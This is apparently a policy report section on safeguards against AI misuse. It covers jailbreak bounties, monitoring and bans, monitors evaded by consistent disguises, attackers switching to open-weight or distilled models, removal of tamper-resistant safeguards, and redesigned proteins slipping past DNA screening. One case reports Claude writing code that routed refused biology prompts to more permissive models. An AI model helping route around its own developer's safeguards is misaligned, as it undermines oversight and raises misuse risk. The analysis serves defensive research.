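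Later research suggests that filters can quickly learn to block new attacks. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reached its best defence against new kinds of jailbreak after 2 to 38 training updates, with a median of two, and kept most of its accuracy on familiar prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that its operators update while it is in use. The deployed version screens the new training examples and is also the starting point for training. This saves effort, but the new version may miss the same attacks as the old one.

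### Greenblatt's case for monitoring and bans

A developer can also try to catch the attacker instead of repairing the model. Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (Redwood Research, January 2024) that a company could prevent most catastrophic misuse this way, even if its models remained as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 was then.

For biology, he proposed removing the dangerous subjects from the main model's training data and offering them only through a separate, more expensive service. Customers would have to identify themselves, for instance with a passport. Several different AI monitors would check each exchange, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. If they found evidence of a weapons project, the company would ban the customer permanently and refer the case to the FBI. It would also ban anyone caught trying to jailbreak the model.

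The monitors don't have to be very good, because the company needs to catch only one of an attacker's requests. Greenblatt supposes that a project takes 100 requests and that the monitors catch each harmful request with a probability of 5% when reviewers can read only 0.1% of all traffic. The chance of catching at least one of the 100 requests is then 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

The table extends this calculation to projects of other sizes. The last column gives the catch rate needed to reduce risk 900-fold, as in the worked example, assuming attackers gain nothing if the company catches them before their last request.

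| Requests the project needs | Chance of catching the attacker at 5% per request | Catch rate per request needed for a factor of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 49% |
| 30 | 79% | 20% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 6.6% |
| 300 | over 99.99% | 2.2% |

For long projects, monitors could achieve a 900-fold reduction even if they miss more than nine harmful requests in ten. This advantage disappears for short projects, and Greenblatt acknowledges that between one and 30 very good answers might be enough to be dangerous. He doubts that so few would help much with bioterrorism, but he isn't a biosecurity expert and says that this could be a crux.

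The calculation also assumes that the monitors have an independent 5% chance of catching an attacker on every request. An attacker with a disguise that always fools them is no more likely to be caught after a hundred requests than after one. If 2% of attackers have such a disguise, the company misses at least 2% of attackers however many requests they make, and the reduction factor can't exceed 50. Greenblatt proposes varying the monitors and hiding parts of each exchange from some of them, so that no single disguise fools them all. Attackers would have few chances to find a disguise that works before being banned, although they could practise on a copy of the system built from open-weight models. He would therefore let red teams practise in the same way, and require that they be very likely to be caught within about 50 varied requests.

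### Identity checks, human review and deterrence

If safeguards catch 5% of requests, an attacker who returns after each ban until they have made 100 requests can expect about five bans. If each new identity takes 15 hours to obtain, as in the earlier example, the bans add 75 hours. If a new account takes ten minutes, or the attacker can return through a reseller, the bans add less than an hour. A passport check also increases the risk of prosecution, because the company can give investigators a name. That risk will deter some people, although nobody has measured how many.

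Human review is the expensive part. On a service with a million requests a day, reviewing 0.1% means reading 1,000 exchanges daily. At ten minutes each, this would take about 21 full-time reviewers, which a large company can afford for a specialist biology service. A general assistant with a billion requests a day would need 21,000 reviewers at the same rate. Greenblatt suggested reviewing only the most suspicious 0.01% of requests on a company's main service, and acknowledged that privacy concerns might rule out even that.

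Anthropic moved away from this approach when it gave offline monitoring less priority, but it has since announced a more ambitious version. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates patterns across many users and conversations with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If it works, the cost of review will fall sharply. But the system would replace the human reviewers Greenblatt relied on to separate real threats from false alarms, and an attacker might learn to fool it too.

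Greenblatt also considered what would happen if hundreds of people tried. With 200 attackers and a 99.4% catch rate, about one would get through. He proposed that more than three open FBI investigations into attempted weapons projects should force the company to close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable. This rule works well if attackers come one after another, since the chance that anyone gets through before the company has caught four is only about 2%. It works less well after somebody publishes a jailbreak, because many attackers may then begin at once. The company must also be willing to close a profitable service before the investigations have finished.

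### Attacks that finish before anyone reacts

Greenblatt expected cybercrime to be easier to control than bioterrorism, because he thought AI would mainly make hackers' labor cheaper. He therefore estimated that a company wanting to keep the damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 harmful requests, if each caused $1,000 of damage. His estimate applied only if models were not vastly better than human hackers, so it looks much less safe for a model such as Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity.

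Automated attacks can also do their damage before anyone responds. In a report on misuse it had found, Anthropic (2026) warned that AI lets attackers operate faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Suppose an automated attack sends 1,000 requests an hour. If monitors catch 5% of requests, they will probably flag the attack within a couple of minutes. But if a person reviews the flag eight hours later, the attack will have sent about 8,000 requests by then, and closing the account won't recover the stolen data.

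Automatic pauses would help. Greenblatt suggested one for biology customers with many requests awaiting review, and a developer could use the same measure against suspected intrusions. But it would also interrupt security staff whose legitimate work looks the same, perhaps during an emergency. According to Peng and colleagues, repair suits harms where each failure does little damage and attackers need sustained help, but rapid response alone may not be adequate where one harmful answer can do great damage.

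### What is a secret jailbreak worth?

Attackers who keep a jailbreak secret can use it until someone else finds the same weakness. If there is a 20% chance each month that a bounty participant finds and reports it, the jailbreak has a 64% chance of lasting two months, long enough for the 60-day project. In 2025 Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would find a jailbreak well before everyone else. By February 2026 it called this plausible, but added that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also block others that nobody has reported.

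Bug bounties are meant to uncover such secrets sooner. Anthropic's program paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks in May 2025. The company calculated that the top payment equaled $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours. By February 2026 it was offering up to $45,000, or $900 an hour for the same 50 hours, and an average of more than 100 people took part each month. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, which makes their discoveries less likely to become public.

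A bounty can succeed without matching what criminals would pay, because most skilled people don't want to help them. It has to persuade honest people to spend time searching and report what they find. The size of the bounty matters more for people who would sell to the highest bidder, and what they could earn elsewhere depends on who is buying. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has less than $30,000 to spend and could not outbid Anthropic, but ten such buyers paying $5,000 each could together. Anthropic argues that a jailbreak sold on the black market stays secret only if every buyer keeps quiet, and that buyers risk detection.

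Cybercriminals can pay more for a jailbreak because they expect to earn the money back. If a gang hopes to make $1 million from a campaign and a jailbreak raises its chance of success by ten percentage points, the jailbreak is worth up to $100,000 to the gang. A state may have no practical spending limit. The $45,000 bounty covers biological questions, where attackers usually have no such income, so it would probably be too low for an equally good jailbreak in cybersecurity. Anthropic watches black markets for prices above its own and would take them as a sign that the program may not be working.

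Automation may soon matter more than the size of the payments. In October 2026, Anthropic published details of its comparison of an automated red-teaming system with the human bounty participants. Across 24 combinations of eight biological questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. A developer with such a tool can find many weaknesses before attackers do and repair them.

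Attackers may eventually build similar tools. If they could find a new jailbreak within two days of each repair, and each repair took three days, they could bypass the safeguard at least 60% of the time. Bans and identity checks could prevent this even if they catch only a small share of requests, because an automated search needs many attempts and each one risks losing the account.

### Models that nobody can recall

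All these measures require the developer to keep control of the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but the old copies still work. *D* is therefore unlimited, and the share of time in which attackers have access rises toward 100%. Greenblatt says that his approach does not help with such models, and that he would not publish the weights of a model that makes biological weapons substantially easier to build unless strong defences or other serious obstacles were in place.

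Theft has the same result, so a developer that relies on quick repair has to protect its weights especially well. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from this claim.

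## What does one developer's safeguard achieve when others offer the same capability?

A developer can protect only its own models. People it turns away may get the same help from another company or an open-weight model, in which case the safeguard moves the risk without reducing it. Criminologists call this displacement. The earlier calculations left out displacement because they assumed that attackers stay with the provider they tried first.

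### Protection follows the least protected route

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to pay for them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. But suppose each landowner on a low-lying island builds one stretch of the sea wall. The water comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so raising the other stretches doesn't help. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule, and a correction by Hirshleifer (1985) gives the formula:

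*X = min xᵢ*

Here xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the protection the whole community gets. Under the opposite rule, called best-shot, the community's protection equals the largest single contribution, as when several teams look for a vaccine and only one has to succeed.

Safeguards against misuse follow the weakest-link rule if attackers know every access route and can switch freely. Each attacker then picks the route with the highest chance of success:

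*p = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)*

Each pᵢ depends on both how capable the model is and how well its developer protects it, so an attacker may prefer a strong model with unreliable safeguards to a weak one with none.

In the worked example, 1,000 attempts a year with an unrestricted model add nine successes. Suppose 90% of the attempts begin with providers whose safeguards stop 99% of them, and the other 10% begin with an equally capable model that has no safeguards. If nobody switches models, 0.98 added successes remain. If everyone who is stopped switches to the unprotected model without difficulty, all nine remain. The protected providers could then make their safeguards perfect, or turn them off, without changing the total. Raising the share of attempts that begin with protected providers to 99.9% wouldn't help either, since every attacker could still reach the unprotected model.

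Real attackers fall between these extremes. The table shows how many added successes remain, depending on how many stopped attackers switch to the unprotected model and how helpful that model is.

| Help from the unprotected model, compared with the protected ones | Nobody switches | 10% switch | 50% switch | Everyone switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.98 | 1.78 | 4.99 | 9.00 |
| Half as much | 0.53 | 0.93 | 2.54 | 4.54 |
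| A tenth as much | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

If every attacker stopped by safeguards on the best models switches to an unprotected model, those safeguards can prevent only the harm that requires a better model than the unprotected one. But if only half of them switch, and the unprotected model is equally good, the safeguards still prevent about four of the nine successes. A developer that calls its safeguards pointless because the same help is available elsewhere is assuming that nearly all stopped attackers would switch.

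### How hard is it to switch?

An attacker refused by one developer's model may not switch to another if the alternative is worse, more expensive or unfamiliar. Researchers have measured the quality and price of alternatives, but nobody has published an estimate of the share of refused attackers who switch. The best evidence on switching comes from individual cases.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes the clearest case. In May, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators connected the request to a platform that gave language model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer knew that the classifiers bothered these customers and had built a fallback that sent a competitor's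 model the requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator regained access within days. Within weeks the developer was working on the platform again, using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform now sent biology prompts to more permissive models, and an automatic test before each release checked that prompts Claude would normally reject were not sent to Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

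The scientists using this platform didn't have to know which models were permissive or open another account, because the software switched for them. One technically skilled intermediary can remove most of the work of switching for many less skilled users. Anthropic does not report how good the other models' answers were, so the case provides more evidence about the ease of switching than about the harm that followed.

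In another case from the report, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic believes that stronger classifiers on its better models pushed the researcher toward these two, and it judged that they gave mostly clerical help. If that is right, the safeguards reduced the help by steering the researcher to weaker models, but did not end the project. The researcher may also have had other reasons for choosing them, such as price.

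Less protected models are often cheaper to use. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same amount of text cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. The cheaper models did not always get as far in the attack, so an attacker would still have to weigh price against quality.

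### How far do open-weight models trail?

A developer's safeguards can keep a new ability out of general circulation only until open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. The research organization Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines scores on many tests. In May 2026, it reported that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The difference was eight points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

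UK AISI tested cyber abilities separately. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for cyber.

| Measurement | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

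The UK institute's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. The simulations also lack active defenders, so a good result doesn't mean the model could break into a well-protected company.

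Describing a model's lag in months can make the difference in ability look small. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed it significantly below the newest leading models. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The later steps take more work and specialist knowledge, so the real gap is larger than the step counts suggest.

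A model that trails the best can still be dangerous. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directed it and gave it initial network access. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a new ability would add nine successes a year, or 0.75 a month, and every developer that has it uses safeguards that are 99% effective. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, the safeguards will have prevented about three successes by then. If it appears after seven months, they will have prevented about five. After that, if switching to the open-weight model takes no money or effort, the safeguards prevent none of the harm that depends on this ability,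 although they may still prevent misuse of newer abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Whether the delay has lasting value depends on how defenders use the time.

None of these measurements predicts the next lag. The UK institute warns that its result does not show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. It also says that its findings do not apply to other fields. A developer of biological safeguards therefore can't assume a lag of four to seven months.

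### Copying a model through its answers

Other developers can shorten the lag by distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and they can also distill a competitor's model without permission. Protecting the model's weights does not prevent this, because distillation requires only its answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, the company had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It described Alibaba's as the largest it had ever measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it has a commercial interest in stopping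 competitors from copying its models.

Copying matters for misuse because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. A classifier that runs beside Claude doesn't screen the exchanges of a model trained on Claude's answers, and that model's developer decides whether to add a classifier of its own. Anthropic reports that in its research, distilled models gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. Much of the gain seems to come from general reasoning ability. If this holds widely, blocking only dangerous questions won't stop others from copying dangerous abilities.

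Safeguards may still slow other developers' efforts to copy a capability. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) tried to copy Claude Fable 5's cyber abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up after the model's cyber safeguards made the attempt less productive. Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. Safeguards on one model can therefore push copying to other models, as they can with direct misuse. The Decoder hypothesizes that distillation could also explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits, since a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of the abilities that Claude's safeguards block.

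### Can safeguards survive in open weights?

Developers of open-weight models could themselves make the least protected models harder to misuse if they built safeguards that users could not remove. Anyone with a copy of a model can remove the usual safeguards. Even the safeguards in place did little to impede UK AISI's tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but repeating them a few times was enough to complete the tests.

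Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that simulates an attacker's retraining during the model's own training, to help the safeguards withstand it. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attacker's retraining procedure could defeat such methods. They also warned that tests can easily make these safeguards look more durable than they are. An attacker who has the weights can practise in private for as long as they like without risking an account ban.

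A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then retrained the models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million word fragments of the removed material. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and they showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

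This is the most promising result for open weights, but it has a serious limit, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore offers the most protection where the information is hard to find. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, which may be able to infer more of what the filter removed. Anthropic found that dangerous abilities can arise from general reasoning, which gives some reason for this concern.

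Filtering training data is probably less useful in cybersecurity, because the skills needed to find a flaw overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair software. It also protects society as a whole only if every developer of a leading open-weight model does it, because one capable model trained on unfiltered data would give attackers what the others had removed. The UK institute concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, although several measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

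### Marginal and absolute standards

If comparable models are already available, a developer has to decide whether to count harm that people could do with those models anyway. Under a marginal standard, the developer estimates how much its release adds to the risk from existing tools, while under an absolute standard it estimates how much harm people could do with its model, even if they could do the same harm with another.

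Suppose an open-weight model with no safeguards already adds nine successful acts of misuse a year, and a company is about to release an equally capable model. If misusers can switch between the two with no difficulty, releasing the second model without safeguards has a marginal risk of zero but an absolute risk of nine. Judging the release by marginal risk can therefore lead to the opposite decision from judging it by absolute risk.

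The marginal standard directs effort to where it can prevent harm and changes how strict a classifier should be. In an earlier example, a mistaken block cost $1 and answering a harmful request caused $10,000 of damage, so the developer should block any request with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If 99% of refused attackers would get equally good help elsewhere, answering a harmful request adds only $100 of damage on average. The threshold then rises to about 1%, and the developer can answer many more legitimate questions.

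An absolute standard keeps the total risk visible, and the developer doesn't have to guess how many attackers would switch to a rival's model. But it may lead the developer to impose heavy restrictions on legitimate users without preventing any harm. Regulators face a similar problem if they hold one company to an absolute limit but not its rivals.

### The suspension of Fable 5

This disagreement became practical in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write a demonstration exploit for one of them.

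On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order placing both models under export controls. The order required it to deny access to foreign nationals anywhere, including those among its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic, the letter did not give specific details of the national security concern.

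Anthropic complied but objected the same day. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It also said that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

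Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and found that the weaker models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached into Fable 5's safety margin and had not given access to the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

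The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same flaws. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

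If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier prevented very little harm, because an attacker could get the same information from a weaker model. The classifier also blocked more of programmers' ordinary requests, and the suspension took the model away from people who were using it to defend their systems.

The government's caution is easier to defend given what officials knew on June 12 than in hindsight. Someone who finds a narrow way past a safeguard may be close to finding a wider one, and officials could not yet know that weaker models would reproduce the result. But an emergency suspension needs a stated condition for ending it. Without one, a company can't tell whether it must fix one technique, show that its model adds no risk, or prove that nobody will find another jailbreak. Anthropic considers that last proof probably impossible.

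One weakness of Anthropic's comparison is that five of the eight models it named as able to write the demonstration were its own. Anthropic had decided how strongly to protect those models, so their availability was partly its own choice. A comparison with models Anthropic could not restrict would have been more convincing, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 met that condition.

### A severity scale that depends on other tools

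The episode convinced Anthropic that companies and governments needed a common way to judge jailbreaks. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it had been developing with partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Reviewers score a jailbreak on the same four criteria as the Frontier Model Forum's later proposal: capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness or if the model has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use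 it is.

Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have received a high capability score. If a jailbreak leads a model to the same flaw today, its severity is zero even though the model does the same thing, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

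Engineers who spend a week blocking access to information about Log4Shell would protect nobody, since attackers can look it up. But discounting whatever is available elsewhere gives odd results for new abilities. If open-weight models match a closed model's cyber abilities in four to seven months, a severe jailbreak of the closed model may drop to CJS-0 in that time without being fixed, even though more people would then have those abilities.

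Anthropic uses a similar comparison for Fable 5's ordinary safeguards. It tries to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and would prefer to allow the rest because defenders need to find and fix them. But it blocks some activities, such as developing ransomware, whether or not other models help with them. Attackers gain far more from these activities than defenders do, so always blocking them does little to hinder legitimate users.

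### Could every developer cite the others?

A marginal standard is dangerous because each company could point to its competitors until none of them protects anything. Anthropic could cite GPT-5.5 to justify a weaker safeguard on Fable 5, and OpenAI could then cite Fable 5 to weaken its own. Each comparison might be accurate, but together they would remove the protection that both companies had provided.

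The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose a regulator lets each new model add one success a year to the risk from existing tools. The first model adds one, and the second, which is somewhat more capable, adds another. After nine such releases, the models have added nine successes a year, although every developer has met the limit. To prevent this, the regulator would have to measure each release against a fixed starting point or set a shared limit for the whole industry.

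Economists have some reason to expect better behavior than this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer argued that the weakest-link rule should make people least inclined to leave the work to others, because nobody else can make up for their own failure. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. A landowner on the island has a strong reason to build the wall as high as the neighbors do, since a low stretch would flood the landowner's own house too.

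Most victims of AI misuse would be outsiders, while the developer pays for its safeguards and may lose customers to a more permissive rival. Even people who all benefit from a shared defence can settle on a weak one. Strengthening one part is a waste of money if the others stay weak, so weak defences can persist as easily as strong ones. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, show that when participants don't know one another's costs, several stable outcomes are possible and even the best of them is inefficient. A company's expectations about its rivals may therefore influence its choice of safeguards as much as its own view of the risk does.

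OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

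These conditions slow a race to the bottom but set no minimum level of protection. If a rival's safeguards reduced risk by a factor of 10, OpenAI could weaken its own from a factor of 900 to a factor of 20 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk would prevent this only if OpenAI believed that many attackers would not switch to the rival's model. OpenAI makes that judgment itself, and nobody has good data on switching. The public announcement may be the most useful condition, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI made one.

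In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind called the safety of advanced AI a global public good. It said that some protections have much less value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do too. For much the same reason, Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

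Supporters of these clauses can reply that keeping a restriction after it has stopped preventing harm does harm of its own. When an ability is available everywhere, attackers use whichever source is convenient, but a company's security staff may be limited to approved products, so a restriction on those products mainly affects defenders. Defenders also benefit from open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organization SaferAI, considers this overstated because, he says, hospitals can't change their methods in a week as ransomware gangs can.

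That reply is strongest for abilities that nobody can withdraw. Once a capable open-weight model is published, people will keep their copies whatever its developer does next, whereas the owner of a hosted model could still add a safeguard. A developer could therefore use a marginal standard without much risk of circular reasoning if it compared its model only with published weights and ordinary tools, and excluded all hosted models, including its own. It would also have to count the attackers who would not bother to switch to an alternative. Under this rule, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the other's hosted models, but both could still relax their safeguards whenever a strong open-weight model appeared.

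The lower limit would then depend on the developers of open-weight models, who face the least outside review. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models before release, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly did not cover open models as of August 2026.

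## Which other barriers can carry the risk that model safeguards leave?

A safeguard on one company's model doesn't stop an attacker who uses another model. Barriers further along the attacker's path, such as a supplier's refusal to sell a dangerous material or a hospital's backup generator, work regardless of which model the attacker used, or whether they used AI at all.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures adaptation and sorts them into three groups. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive to attempt, for instance by credibly threatening punishment. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage when one does succeed. Suppose criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can keep staff contact details private (avoidance), train staff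 to recognize such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust what they steal (remedy).

### How outside barriers lower the required factor

The three groups roughly match the three quantities that determine residual harm: the number of attempts, the added chance that each one succeeds, and the damage per success. In the worked example, the model's safeguards must reduce risk by a factor of 900. An independent outside barrier that stops 90% of the added successes lowers the required factor to 90.

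Several weaker measures together can have a similar effect, because their reductions multiply. If police work halves the number of attempts, better defences cut the chance of success by 80%, and emergency planning halves the damage from each success, expected harm falls to a twentieth. If the limit is on total harm, the required factor then falls from 900 to 45.

Outside barriers also reduce the risk that existed before AI, which model safeguards cannot do. In the example, one attempt a year succeeds without AI and ten succeed with an unrestricted model. A barrier that stops 90% of these attempts, whether or not they use AI, lowers these figures to 0.1 and one, so even with no safeguards on the model, there would be no more successes than before it existed.

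All this assumes that the barrier is as good at stopping people who got past the model's safeguards as it is at stopping everyone else. A trained virologist may be better than a novice both at disguising questions and at persuading a supplier. The required factor therefore depends on how many of the people who beat the safeguards the barrier still stops:

| Share of these people whom the barrier stops | Factor the model's safeguards must achieve |
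|---|---|
| 99% | 9 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 50% | 450 |
| None | 900 |

Suppose a barrier stops 90% of attackers in general but only half of the skilled ones. A developer who planned for a factor of 90 could then be left with five times the tolerable risk.

### DNA synthesis screening

The best-studied barrier outside the model is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Many of these suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Someone who has designed a harmful protein or virus on a computer needs the physical DNA to make it, so the supplier can stop a project that a model has already helped to plan.

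Most screening of DNA orders has been voluntary, and the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes it as inconsistent across the industry, so the share of orders screened is uncertain. Companies also have a growing incentive to skip screening, because its cost makes up more of the price as DNA gets cheaper.

With the FBI's approval, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested DNA suppliers by ordering DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, using a customer with no ties to influenza research. Esvelt (2024), who led the work, told the US Senate that 36 companies shipped it. According to Quillette (2026), only one company noticed a potential hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The companies that shipped included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's voluntary biosecurity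 body, so membership was a poor guide to whether a company would stop an order.

If an attacker had picked one of the 38 companies at random, screening would have stopped about 5% of attempts and lowered the required factor only from 900 to about 853. It would have stopped even fewer if attackers could try another company after a refusal. But the team had disguised its orders, and the University of Nebraska Medical Center dates the screening practices to October 2023. The test also measured only whether companies shipped the DNA. A skilled person could have used that DNA to make the virus, but most novices in the laboratory trial described earlier could not complete even simplified versions of the necessary work.

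Better screening software would not have solved the whole problem. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, point out that US rules on dangerous pathogens did not cover what the team ordered, so the companies had no legal duty to restrict it. Even with perfectly accurate software, a company can ship something dangerous if the rules don't cover it. A classifier that never looks for a certain kind of request has the same gap in scope.

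The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned further tests for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes varying both the customers and the risk of the sequences they order, which can help distinguish failures to check the buyer from failures to check the DNA.

### AI-designed proteins and the 97% detection rate

AI can also weaken screening. Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, but protein design tools can change a protein's sequence while preserving its structure and possibly its function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested on computers whether such proteins would escape detection. The researchers generated about 76,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins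 test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

The researchers then worked with the software's makers to repair the tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the repaired tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to keep working. The researchers judged this likelihood by computer, without making the proteins, so some of the 3% that the tools missed may be useless to an attacker, and a few of the designs that the researchers left out of the calculation may work.

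The 97% rate is also an average over several tools and applies only where a supplier uses a repaired one. The share of the risk that screening removes is roughly the detection rate multiplied by coverage, as with a safeguard on a model. Suppose, generously, that screening stops 97% of all harmful orders at the companies that use it. The table shows the factor by which the model's safeguards must still reduce the risk if attackers don't switch suppliers.

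| Share of harmful orders that go to companies with good screening | Share of harmful orders stopped | Factor the model's safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 27 |
| 95% | 92% | 71 |
| 80% | 78% | 202 |
| 50% | 49% | 464 |

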